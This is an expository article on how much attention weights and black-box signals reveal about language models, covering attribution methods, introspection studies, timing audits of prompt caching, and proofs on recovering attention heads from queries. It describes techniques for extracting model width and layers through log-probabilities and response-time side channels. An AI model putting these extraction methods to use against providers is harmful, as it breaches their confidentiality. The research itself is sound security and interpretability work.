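If some heads matter and others don't, a researcher can try to learn which ones to trust. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues give every head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and score a piece of text $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the text, averaged over the tokens of the reply. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, blocked all attention to random parts of each prompt 32 times, and measured how the probability of the original reply changed. The coefficients that best predicted those changes then served for new prompts too.

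The resulting scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as a separate set of random removals for each prompt did. A plain average over heads did much worse, and for Phi-3.5-mini it was often badly wrong. For one question about a football game, the head with the highest coefficient attended mostly to the distances of the field goals mentioned in the reply, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero attended mostly to unrelated text. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

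The training took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new reply afterwards took less than half the time of a single run. So attention weights contain good information about influence, but researchers had to measure influence first to extract that information.

RIFT needs no training. Jin and colleagues treat the model as an electrical network in which every token in every layer is a junction. They average the heads in each layer. The conductance of a link between two different positions is half the attention weight, and its resistance is 1 divided by the conductance. A weight of 0.5 therefore gives a resistance of 4, and a weight of 0.02 gives 100. Links that represent a residual connection, from a position to itself in the next layer, have a resistance of at most 2. A token's score is

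$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\text{lowest total resistance of any route from } s \text{ to the answer}}$$

One weak link makes a whole route weak, so a high score requires at least one route with no weak links.

The researchers compared this score with measured influence in 576 prompts, using four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. In each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time with tokens of a similar kind and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They tested each token twice, with different replacements. The table shows the range of average rank correlations across nine sets of prompts. I calculated the middle three rows from the published differences, so they are approximate.

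| Score | Correlation with measured influence |
|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Strongest attention weight from the answer position in any layer | 0.38 to 0.60 |
| Attention rollout, which adds up all routes | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Attention flow, which measures the capacity of all routes together | −0.12 to 0.19 |
| Closeness to the answer | −0.19 to 0.12 |

Even a perfect score could not have reached a correlation of 1, because the measurements are noisy. The effects of two replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, so it predicted that effect nearly as well as a second replacement did.

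Rollout and flow did badly because early tokens have many more routes to the answer. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, whatever the tokens were. This need not contradict Herasimchyk and colleagues, who used a version of rollout to predict the average influence of each position over many texts. Differences in content largely cancel out in such an average. The methods also differed, since Jin and colleagues used the standard version of rollout, which assumes an even split between attention and residual connections.

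On the artificial prompts that made up most of the test, RIFT scored 0.52 to 0.63. Simply marking the records needed for the answer, which anyone could do by reading the prompt, would have scored 0.65 to 0.70. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, RIFT did better than a similar marker, scoring 0.68 and 0.67 for the two models against 0.61 and 0.60. It also ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 of those prompts. No prompt was longer than 307 tokens, no model had more than 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token, so these results don't show that the method would work on a document as long as a thirty-page lease.

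### When an average is informative

Average attention can still help estimate how sensitive a model's predictions throughout a document are to each token. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) averaged the attention each token received from itself and all later positions, across all heads. They weighted the attention by the size of what each head passed on and removed the effect of position. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this average correlated at 0.635 with how strongly the model's predictions throughout the document responded to tiny changes in each token. Without the weighting by size, the correlation was 0.534.

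The average was also similar across models. When the researchers compared 67 open models on the same documents, each model's ranking typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others. For different documents, theVALUE was 0.02. The tenant could therefore run a small open model on a page of the lease and get a reasonable idea of which words other models attend to overall, at least for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the longest tested.

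That would not identify the clause behind "sixty days", because most of the predictions in such an average concern the wording of the lease and only the last few concern the tenant's question. Attention should also work best for changes much smaller than deleting a clause, as in the two-token example, where adding 1 to a value had an effect equal to the weight.

For a single answer, attention is most informative when researchers have checked which heads predict influence, or when they look for one strong route to the answer. An average over all heads and layers is a poor substitute, especially if it includes the first token. Attention weights are conclusive only when they are zero. If no later token gives a passage any weight in any layer, the passage can't affect what the model calculates after it, but this happens only if something blocks attention to the passage.

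### What a model says it attended to

The tenant could ask the chatbot, "Which part of the lease did you pay attention to?" If it names clause 7, it may well be right about what shaped the answer, but any careful reader would also have named clause 7. The reply is too vague to be true or false as a claim about attention weights.

Models can report some facts about their own internal activity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models from three families could report the position in the text where researchers had altered their internal activity. These reports depended on two small groups of attention heads. "Router" heads supplied the location, and "gate" heads affected whether the model reported it. The researchers could suppress a report by intervening on the gate heads, even when the router heads still supplied the location.

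The reports were therefore causally connected to the change, unlike a plausible guess. But a model may undergo a change and report nothing. The experiments covered six versions of one task, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Locating an artificial disturbance is also much simpler than describing how thousands of heads normally distribute their weight.

It is unclear whether anyone has checked a model's account of its attention against the measured attention weights. Rezaee and colleagues tested models' explanations only against influence on the answer.

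A researcher with an open model could run the missing test by separating attention from relevance. Relevant sentences often get a lot of attention, so a model asked which sentence it attended to could match the weights by guessing the relevant one. The researcher could, for example, artificially raise the attention on the parking clause while the tenant's question was still about notice, and then ask the model. If the model named the parking clause more often as the added attention grew, its report would depend at least partly on its attention. If it kept naming clause 7, its report would probably be based on the content of the lease.

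## What do response times and token probabilities reveal?

Response times can reveal differences in how much calculation two models do, even when their answers are the same. For example, two models might give the same answer to a question about a lease, although one compares every token with every earlier token and the other skips many of those comparisons.

For example, *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.0 percent on RULER with full attention and 87.3 percent with FlexPrefill, a method that skips parts of the attention calculation. Users could not tell the two apart by their answers, but in timings of 128,000-token prompts, the reply began after 31 seconds with full attention and 18 seconds with FlexPrefill.

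The software draws each token in a reply from a list of possible tokens, often more than 100,000, each with its own probability. The reply shows only the tokens drawn, but the full list of probabilities has a mathematical structure that depends on the size of the vectors inside the model.

### How processing time grows with length

A model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called **prefill**, and then writes the reply one token at a time. On an idle server, most of the delay before the first token comes from prefill.

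Let $n$ be the number of tokens in the prompt and $d$ the model's width, the length of each token's vector. A standard layer has about $12d^2$ learned numbers. About $4d^2$ compute the queries, keys and values and merge the heads' outputs, and the other $8d^2$ belong to the small network that follows. Each learned number is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so this work takes about $24nd^2$ operations.

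Attention also has to match tokens with each other. Computing all the scores takes $2n^2d$ operations, and adding up the weighted value vectors takes another $2n^2d$. As *CWM* (2025) explains in its own count, causal masking makes half of this work unnecessary, which leaves $2n^2d$. The ratio of the two kinds of work is

$$\frac{2n^2d}{24nd^2}=\frac{n}{12d}$$

When the prompt's length $n$ is below $12d$ tokens, where $d$ is the model's width, most of the computation grows in proportion to the length. Above that threshold, most of it grows with the square of the length. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of layers. For a model with a width of 8,192, it is 98,304 tokens.

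| Prompt length in tokens | Share of work that grows with the square | Effect of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8% | 2.2 times the work |
| 32,768 | 25% | 2.5 times |
| 98,304 | 50% | 3.0 times |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 3.8 times |

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same threshold to justify leaving the length-dependent part out of its estimates. However, the constant 12 depends on the model's proportions and on how one counts the computation. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the crossover at $8d$, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of roughly 8,000. It assumes a larger network after attention and doesn't halve the attention work, which would raise the crossover to $16d$.

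The rule matches measurements fairly well. In the timings from *Token Sparse Attention*, full attention took 0.68 seconds for 8,000 tokens and 31.04 seconds for 128,000, which is 46 times as long for 16 times the length. The rule predicts about 50 times as long for a width of 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, while purely quadratic growth would give 256 times.

In *VSPrefill*, Chen (2026) timed Qwen3-4B, which has a width of 2,560. At 256,000 tokens, attention took 58 seconds, which was 90 percent of the delay before the first token, close to the 89 percent the rule predicts. At a million tokens, attention took more than an hour. With quadratic growth, it would have taken about 15 minutes, so something other than the number of operations must have slowed the system down.

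### Why full attention can look linear

Most prompts are far shorter than $12d$, and at those lengths a full-attention model's response time grows almost linearly with prompt length. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) timed 17 sets of open weights on small desktop machines. Some had full attention in every layer, while others used sliding windows or mixed attention with recurrent or similar layers. For every one, a straight line explained at least 98.6 percent of the variation in the time to first token.

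This doesn't mean the designs scale alike, because the tests used only four prompt lengths, from 128 to 8,192 tokens, and a straight line closely fits almost any rising curve over so few points. A full-attention model with a width of 4,096 would score 99.9 percent on this measure, based on its operation count. Even purely quadratic growth would score 94 percent.

*Denoising Surface* (2026) found that a straight line also fit well up to 32,000 tokens for LLaDA2.0, a language model that refines blocks of text instead of writing one token after another. Adding a squared term consistently improved the fit, but only slightly for the longest prompts. A tester who wants to detect full attention from the curve needs prompts long enough for the squared term to stand out from the noise. On a wide model, that can mean 100,000 tokens or more.

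The speed of a reply can reveal more than the delay before it. A model with full attention reads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens each time it writes a new one, so each token takes longer as the context grows. *ATMA* (2026) measured this effect on a single graphics processor. As the context grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the time per output token rose from about 2.3 to 16.4 milliseconds in models with attention, but stayed nearly flat in recurrent models. Timing can therefore distinguish these two types, at least when nobody else is using the machine. A hybrid with only a few full-attention layers would be harder to identify, because its times would also rise, but more slowly.

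### Queues, batches and caches

Response times measured through a commercial service include much more than the model's own computation. The request travels over the internet, may wait in a queue, and then shares a processor with other people's requests. Servers process requests in batches because this produces more text per second overall, but each user may wait longer. When Bhimani and colleagues raised the load on one machine from one request at a time to 64, the typical gap between Llama 3.1 8B's output tokens rose from 72 to 521 milliseconds. That is a larger change than *ATMA* measured between short and very long contexts.

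The gap also depends on the hardware and the number format. On an idle machine, the same Llama model's gap fell from 72 to 26 milliseconds when the researchers used a version with most of its weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16.

Hardware can also change how response time grows with prompt length. Splitting models between two machines that worked like stations on an assembly line cut the time for 8,192-token prompts by about a third but left it about the same for 128-token prompts. This slower growth with length could hide part of the upward bend that full attention causes in the timing curve.

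Prompt caching can also distort response times. The provider keeps the keys and values from a recent prompt and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same tokens. If a tester sends one page of a lease, then two pages, then three, the server may have to process only the newest page each time. The tester could then learn little from the response times about the effect of total length. Bhimani and colleagues avoided this by turning caching off and starting every prompt with different tokens.

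Caching also affects ordinary chats, because each request repeats the earlier turns. The delay before each reply may hardly grow during a long conversation, even though the model still receives all of it. If the application then deletes the oldest turns, the new request matches the stored one only through the system prompt, so the next reply should take longer to start. A sudden delay in a long chat could therefore come from rolling deletion, but a busy server or an expired cache could also cause it.

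### The prompt-caching audit

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 API providers for prompt caching by measuring the time to first token in September and October 2024. For each test, they collected 250 measurements for new prompts of 5,000 random letters and 250 for prompts that began the same way as one sent shortly before. Without caching, both sets should have the same distribution.

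They compared the sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F(t)$ is the share of replies that began within $t$ seconds, the test looks for the largest lead of the repeated prompts over the new ones:

$$D=\max_t\,\bigl[F_{\text{repeated}}(t)-F_{\text{new}}(t)\bigr]$$

For example, if 60 percent of the repeated prompts but only 20 percent of the new ones got a reply within 0.3 seconds, $D$ would be at least 0.4. The test makes no assumption about how the delays are distributed, so it suits response times, where a few very slow replies can distort an average. The researchers required a result that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 times in each set, the share of repeated prompts answered within some time limit must exceed the share of new ones by about 27 percentage points.

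The researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another customer's. Someone could in principle have learned from a fast reply that another customer had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, but the researchers could not reconstruct other people's prompts in practice. At least five providers made changes after the researchers informed them, so these results describe the services as they were in 2024.

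Finding no timing difference is less informative, because a provider can cache prompts without any effect that an outsider could detect. DeepSeek's API reported using cached tokens, but response times did not differ significantly.

The most interesting result for attention concerns OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI had not published its architecture. Some embedding models use causal masking, as chat models do, while in others every token can draw on the whole text. (Researchers call these decoder-only and encoder models.)

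Gu and colleagues found that the model responded faster to a text that shared its first 95 percent with an earlier one but ended differently. With causal masking, the keys and values of the shared part don't depend on the ending, so the server can reuse them. In an encoder, a new ending changes the earlier tokens' vectors from the first layer's output onward, so the stored values would be wrong. The output also changed with the ending, so the server wasn't just returning a stored result. The researchers concluded that the model was a decoder-only transformer.

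This conclusion assumes that the model was a transformer, because a recurrent network could also save its state after the shared part. If it was a transformer, the response times show that no token in the model gives any attention weight to later tokens, but not how a token divides its weight among earlier ones.

### Width from token probabilities

The last step of a language model turns a vector of $d$ numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. If the final vector is $(a, b)$, the scores might be

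$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad 2a-b$$

The prompt determines $a$ and $b$, but the third score is always the sum of the first two. Someone who collected the scores from many prompts would find that only two of the four numbers can vary freely, so the width is 2. In the same way, a real model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 produces lists of 100,000 scores that vary in only 4,096 independent directions. A large enough table of these lists has a rank equal to the width.

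Log-probabilities work almost as well as scores because, for each prompt, the two differ only by a constant. Rounding errors make an exact count of the directions unreliable, so researchers look for a sharp drop in their strength instead.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). At the time, the API returned the log-probabilities of several likely tokens and let developers raise or lower any token's score. Together, these features exposed enough of the list to find the width. The researchers found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each, and OpenAI confirmed all three. They also found the correct width of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request.

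The attack also recovered the entire last layer of ada and babbage, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the models' outputs. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers. Attention takes place in those layers, so even this unusually successful attack did not recover any queries or keys.

The method measures how many directions a model uses, which is not always its official width. The smallest GPT-2 model has a width of 768, but the test gave 757 because the model effectively uses only that many directions. A provider could also mislead testers on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made the same GPT-2 model appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding faint random signals to its last step.

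OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, and most commercial APIs stopped letting users adjust token scores.

### The 2026 study of restricted interfaces

In July 2026, Ellis, Wang and colleagues examined what an outsider could still learn from an API that reports only the log-probability of the token it produced (*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*). Because they could not control the scores, they sampled each prompt a huge number of times, until the same tokens had come up for many different prompts. They then estimated the model's width from the resulting table of log-probabilities.

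On 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23 percent on average. Four were exactly right and 12 were within 10 percent, but the worst missed by 49 to 64 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, even the largest sampling budget produced an estimate between 1,655 and 3,077. Too few samples make a model look narrower than it is, so for some models the result is closer to a lower limit than an estimate.

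For depth, the number of layers, they turned to response times. With long enough prompts, attention dominates prefill, and the time is roughly

$$T\approx\alpha+\beta L n^2 d$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from models whose design they knew. Timing reveals only the product of depth and width, so they needed a separate figure for the width to work out the depth. They then calculated the total number of parameters from both, assuming the proportions of a typical Llama model.

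For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 53 percent for depth and size, even when the tester knew the true width. At that rate, a depth estimate for a 40-layer model would be off by about 21 layers. When the researchers used their own width estimates and a budget of about 800 billion tokens, the average errors were about 40 percent for width, 25 percent for depth and 65 percent for size. Oddly, the depth estimates were more accurate with the estimated width than with the true one. This may be because the two averages cover different models, or because errors in width and timing happened to cancel.

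The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. Gu and colleagues paid $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens in 2024, so 200 billion tokens would cost $10,000 to $50,000 at those prices. Nearly all of that would be spent on estimating the width, since the timing measurements use only about 10 million tokens.

Even a tester with that budget would run into two problems. The researchers collected their data on machines they controlled, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing method in varied serving environments. They got similar errors when they calibrated on one type of processor and tested on another, but a public service also has queues and changing loads. The method also gave wrong results for the hybrid Qwen3.5 models unless they were fitted separately, because only some of their layers need computation that grows with $n^2$. A tester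 who doesn't know the type of model can't tell which fit to use.

Many of the newest commercial models also return no log-probabilities, so this way of estimating the width doesn't work on them. Testers can still measure response times, but without knowing the width they can estimate only the product of width and depth, and only after calibrating on comparable hardware.

A model's text output alone can also give a rough idea of its size. Ellis and colleagues describe Bojie Li's method of asking a model obscure factual questions, on the theory that a model needs more parameters to memorize more facts.

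### Why the attention weights stay hidden

These studies inferred a model's type, width, depth and size with widely varying accuracy, but those properties don't determine the context window. Ellis and colleagues studied Granite 3.0 8B and Granite 3.1 8B, which both have 40 layers and a width of 4,096, but they identified only the older model as having a window too short for their timing test.

None of the studies recovered the attention weights on a given prompt either. Response times can't reveal them with ordinary full attention, because a weight of 0.9 takes as long to compute as a weight of 0.001. If the tenant rewrote the lease so that clause 7 got ten times as much attention, without changing the number of tokens, the reply would take just as long to start.

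Methods that skip parts of the calculation could be an exception. Chen's method predicts which tokens will get the most attention and computes only enough to cover a set share of the total attention. A prompt with widely scattered attention should therefore take longer than an equally long prompt with concentrated attention. A very careful tester might measure that difference, but it would combine all heads and layers, so it wouldn't show whether the attention had gone to clause 7 or to the clause on pets.

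## Could unlimited queries reveal the attention pattern?

A tester who could send a model every possible input and record every output would know the model's behavior completely, but would still have to infer the attention weights from it. That is possible only if the weights are **identifiable**, meaning that only one set of weights could have produced the behavior.

Whether a hidden value is identifiable doesn't depend on how many queries it would take to find. If only one eight-digit code opens a door, trial and error can identify it, though this may take 100 million attempts. But if a program adds two secret numbers and displays only their sum, no number of runs will reveal either one.

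Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, puts the condition formally. Let $f_\theta$ be the function that a model with parameters $\theta$ computes, and let $P(\theta)$ be some internal property, such as the attention weight on clause 7 for a given prompt. Behavior can determine $P$ only if

$$f_\theta = f_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; P(\theta) = P(\theta')$$

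so that any two models with the same behavior also share the property.

### Recovering a single attention head

For a very small model, the answer is yes. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that a tester can recover a single attention head exactly from its outputs. Their model takes a list of vectors, which the tester can choose freely, and returns one number. (A "query" in this work is a request to the model, not the query vector in the attention formula.)

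In the simplest case each vector is a single number, so its length $d$ is 1. The model then has two parameters: $W$, which combines the query and key calculations, and $v$, which turns a token into its value. For the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the output is

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v\,x_i, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{W x_i x_N}}{\sum_m e^{W x_m x_N}}$$

The tester first sends the single token 1. It gets all the attention because there are no other tokens, so the output is $v$, which is 2 in this example.

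Next, the tester sends the two tokens (2, 1). Their values are 4 and 2, and the output is an average of the two, weighted by attention. If the model returns 3.5, then

$$4\alpha + 2(1-\alpha) = 3.5$$

and the attention weight on the first token is 0.75. The scores of the two tokens are $2W$ and $W$, so the ratio of their weights is $e^{W}$. That ratio is 0.75 to 0.25, or 3, which makes $W = \ln 3$, about 1.10.

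These two queries also reveal the attention weights for every other input. For example, without sending the tokens (3, 2, 1), the tester can calculate that their weights are in the ratio 27 to 9 to 3, or about 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08.

For longer vectors of width $d$, $v$ has $d$ entries and $W$ has $d^2$, so the method takes $d$ one-token queries and $d^2$ two-token queries, or about 16.8 million in total for a width of 4,096. A head's query and key vectors are often much shorter than the model's width, perhaps 128 numbers, and Bhattamishra and colleagues give a faster method for such heads. Its number of queries grows with $128 \times 4{,}096$ instead of $4{,}096^2$.

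The method fails if $v$ is zero. The head then always returns zero, so its attention weights don't affect the output and no query can reveal them.

Adding a simple feed-forward network after the head doesn't protect the weights if the network has no bias terms, which are constants added to its calculations. The usual network in this theory uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The tester sends an input, then sends it again with every sign reversed. The attention weights stay the same because each score multiplies two tokens, so the two minus signs cancel. Subtracting one output from the other removes the effect of the ReLU, and the tester can continue as before.

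Rounded outputs make the weight harder to recover. Suppose the weight on the first token of (2, 1) is 0.999, so that $W$ is about 6.9. The output is 3.998, but a model that rounds to one decimal place returns 4.0. The tester would conclude that the weight is exactly 1 and that $W$ is infinite.

Smaller inputs largely solve this problem. With the tokens (1.1, 0.1), the scores are closer together and the output rounds to 1.5, which gives an estimate for $W$ of about 6.2. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a version of this approach works in general if the parameters aren't too large and the nonzero entries of $v$ aren't too small. Under stronger assumptions, a tester can estimate $W$ even when they can see only whether the model's output is positive.

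### Heads that no query can separate

When a layer has several heads, the tester sees only their combined effect. Suppose a model has two heads that both have $W = \ln 3$, with values of 5 and −3. For the input (2, 1), the first head returns 8.75 and the second −5.25, for a total of 3.5. If both values were 1, each head would return 1.75, and the total would again be 3.5. The totals match for every input because the two heads always have the same attention weights, so only the sum of their values affects the output.

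Bhattamishra and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that the parameters of multi-head attention are not identifiable in general. But both versions in this example have the same attention weights in every head and differ only in how they divide a total value of 2.

The same is true of a better-known ambiguity described in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). Doubling every entry of a head's queries and halving every entry of its keys changes the parameters but not the attention scores, so a tester who wants only the attention weights can ignore the ambiguity.

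Heads that cancel each other are a bigger problem. The single head from the first example could be joined by two more that share some other $W$ and have values of 5 and −5. This pair would contribute nothing to any output, so its attention weights could be anything. The original head gives the first token of (2, 1) a weight of 0.75, but the average over all three heads could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.92, depending on the pair's weights. The model's behavior therefore doesn't determine what a heatmap averaged over heads would show.

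Training is unlikely to produce heads that cancel each other out exactly. Heads that nearly cancel would leave a faint trace in the output, which is enough to identify them in theory but easy to miss in practice.

### Separating the remaining heads

Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that these are the only obstacles in a single attention layer that outputs one number. They merge all heads with the same $W$ by adding their values, then discard any merged head whose total is zero. A tester can recover every remaining head, but not their original order.

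This is consistent with the proof that multi-head parameters are not identifiable, which concerns the original list of heads, where the heads with values 5 and −3 are separate. Kim and Kim recover only the merged list, in which those two become one head with a value of 2.

Their method separates the heads by repeating a token. Suppose the model has the head from the first example, with $W = \ln 3$ and $v = 2$, and a second head with $W = 0$ and $v = 1$, which spreads its attention evenly. The tester sends a 2 followed by $m$ copies of 1, then subtracts the output for a single 1, which is 3. The remainder is

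$$R(m) = \frac{6}{m+3} + \frac{1}{m+1}$$

Each copy draws attention away from the 2, but more slowly in the first head, which gives the 2 three times as much weight as each copy. For one to four copies, the remainders are 2.00, 1.53, 1.25 and 1.06. If known exactly, these four numbers uniquely determine the four unknowns, a $W$ and a $v$ for each head.

With longer vectors, the tester has to repeat this for many directions in the input. Each round produces one result per head, in no known order, so the tester also has to work out which results belong to the same head. Kim and Kim do this by testing sums of directions. A head's score for the sum of two directions equals the sum of its scores for each, and results from different heads almost never satisfy that equation.

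For $H$ merged heads, the method takes exactly

$$4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$$

queries if the tester knows $H$. That is five in the example, counting the single 1. A layer with 32 heads and a width of 4,096 would take about 2.1 billion.

Kim and Kim also found that if two models give the same outputs on every three-token input, they have the same merged heads. The recovery method uses inputs of up to $2H + 1$ tokens, however, because the three-token proof shows that the merged heads are unique but not how to find them.

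Their experiments show that a model can be identifiable in theory but hard to recover in practice. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, the method recovered every head in every test, including models with 132,096 parameters. The researchers then rounded the outputs to ordinary double precision, about 16 digits, which is still more accurate than all but a few measuring instruments in any science. With vectors of length 3, the method still succeeded for 99 of 100 models with two heads, but for only one of 100 with four heads and none with eight.

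### From the theorems to a chat model

Nearly every assumption behind these proofs fails for chat models. Some of the differences only increase the number of queries needed, while others might make the attention weights impossible to determine even with unlimited queries.

| What the proofs assume | What a chat tester has | Type of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens can be any vectors of real numbers | A fixed vocabulary | Possibly one of principle |
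| Exact numerical outputs, without sampling | Sampled text, sometimes with rounded probabilities | Mostly practical |
| One layer | Dozens of layers | Practical for some simple designs, open for complete models |
| A known architecture | Often an unpublished one | Possibly one of principle |
| Full control of the input | A hidden system prompt | Possibly one of principle |

With unlimited queries, a tester can estimate the probability of each reply as accurately as desired, but each additional decimal digit takes 100 times as many samples. Measuring a probability near 0.5 to within 0.001 takes about 960,000 samples, and measuring it to 16 digits would take more than $10^{31}$.

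Better methods may not need such precision. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer layer, including residual connections, a feed-forward network and up to eight attention heads. The largest layer they recovered had just over a million parameters. Even when the layer calculated in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the copy's outputs on new inputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8 percent. So the failures in Kim and Kim's rounding test were at least partly due to the method they used.

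Zheng and colleagues needed less than half a query per parameter at the largest model size, but each query returned a vector of 256 numbers, whereas a chat user gets a sampled word. They still assumed that the architecture was known and that the input vectors could be chosen freely, and their model had no position encoding.

In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* described whether deep softmax attention is identifiable as an open problem. By October, Konda had proved that a stack of single-head attention layers is identifiable for almost all parameter values, once each layer's queries and keys are combined into scores and all the value calculations are combined into one. In principle, therefore, depth alone doesn't hide the attention weights.

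The exception is when a layer makes all its output vectors identical. Attention scores in later layers then can't affect the model's output, so no test can determine the parameters that produce them. But we still know the attention weights in those later layers, which must be equal because identical vectors get identical scores.

Depth makes recovery much harder. An attention layer averages its inputs, which makes them more alike. In Konda's analysis, a small difference $\varepsilon$ between tokens shrinks to roughly $\varepsilon^3$ in each layer, so a difference of 0.1 becomes about 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. In one experiment, Konda assumed that the tester knew every parameter of a small model except one in its last layer. Raising the noise in the output from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-7}$ increased the typical error in the estimate of that parameter from 0.5 to 131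 percent.

Chat models should lose differences more slowly because residual connections carry information past each attention layer. Konda's proof does not cover residual connections, causal masking or multiple heads. Zheng and colleagues describe another new method that recovers small multilayer models with residual connections, but it needs very high precision and the final vector at every position.

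Attention weights that a tester could identify by sending arbitrary vectors may be impossible to identify when the tester can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose tokens A and B have the same value vector but different key vectors. Any text made up only of A and B then produces the same output, however the head divides its attention, so a tester limited to those two tokens could never find the weights. A real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens offers far more variety, but none of these proofs shows whether it offers enough for a deep model.

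**Hidden text and unknown designs.** A hidden system prompt rules out the one-token query that gave $v = 2$, because the model always receives other tokens first. With unlimited queries, the tester could learn how the model and prompt together respond to every message, but a different model with a different prompt might give the same replies. An unknown architecture adds a similar ambiguity, since each proof shows only that the answer is unique among models of one type.

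Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finite Probes Suffice* that a finite number of tests can be enough to identify a network's entire function. If the network has a known design with $q$ parameters and uses only smooth functions, almost any $2q + 1$ inputs are enough. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 16 billion inputs. The tester would need exact outputs and would still have to find the one function that fits them all.

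No finite number of inputs is enough to tell apart all networks that use ReLU, a function with a sharp corner at zero. However many inputs the tester has tried, two of these networks can give the same outputs on all of them and differ in a narrow range between two of the inputs.

### The same behavior from different mechanisms

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that no test of their outputs after two steps can tell apart. Each has four units that switch on or off, with some random errors. In one system the units feed back into each other, while in the other the signal passes along a chain. After two steps, the two systems have the same probability of giving each output for any input. The paper also proves that every network with feedback of this kind has a twin without feedback that behaves identically at any chosen delay.

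Recording just one internal unit was enough to give odds of 20 to 1 for the correct system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduced this to about four trials.

He and colleagues derive a general lower limit on the number of trials a test needs. Suppose a test may wrongly accept a claim about a mechanism with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and is certain to accept it eventually if it is true. The average number of trials $N$ then satisfies

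$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{D^*}$$

Here $D^*$ is the average information each trial provides for distinguishing the true mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false, assuming the tester chooses the best experiments the available access allows. For the two four-unit systems, $D^*$ is zero if the tester sees only inputs and outputs at that delay, so no number of trials is enough. Access to one internal unit makes $D^*$ positive.

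They also studied ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, that differed only in their random starting point. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Each of the ten models got between 91 and 99 percent of these right.

To find out which attention heads carried the answer, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt with a different right answer and copied the outputs of selected heads into the first run. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then ranked the second prompt's answer above the first's more than 90 percent of the time. In two of the ten models, a single head was enough. In another, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. They checked every pair of heads in that model and none was sufficient, but the search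 could have missed a set of three or four. One of the single-head models was 99 percent accurate, and the five-head model was 97 percent accurate.

The mechanism could also change while accuracy stayed nearly the same. In the run followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent for most of training, but the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93 to 29 percent.

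The ten models are weaker evidence than the four-unit systems that outside testing is limited in principle, because models with similar accuracy can still behave differently. These ten probably gave different probabilities on many prompts, so a more detailed outside test might distinguish them. That test would show how many heads they use only if the tester already knew how the number of heads affects the outputs.

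### Several explanations with full access

Even someone who can read every number inside a model may find more than one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, a rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible **circuit**, a part of the network that might do the task by itself.

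They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. They then described what each unit in a circuit did as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 descriptions fitted each circuit's internal activity, more than 45,000 in all. They also took the opposite approach, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for each in the network, and found both, in 159 different arrangements.

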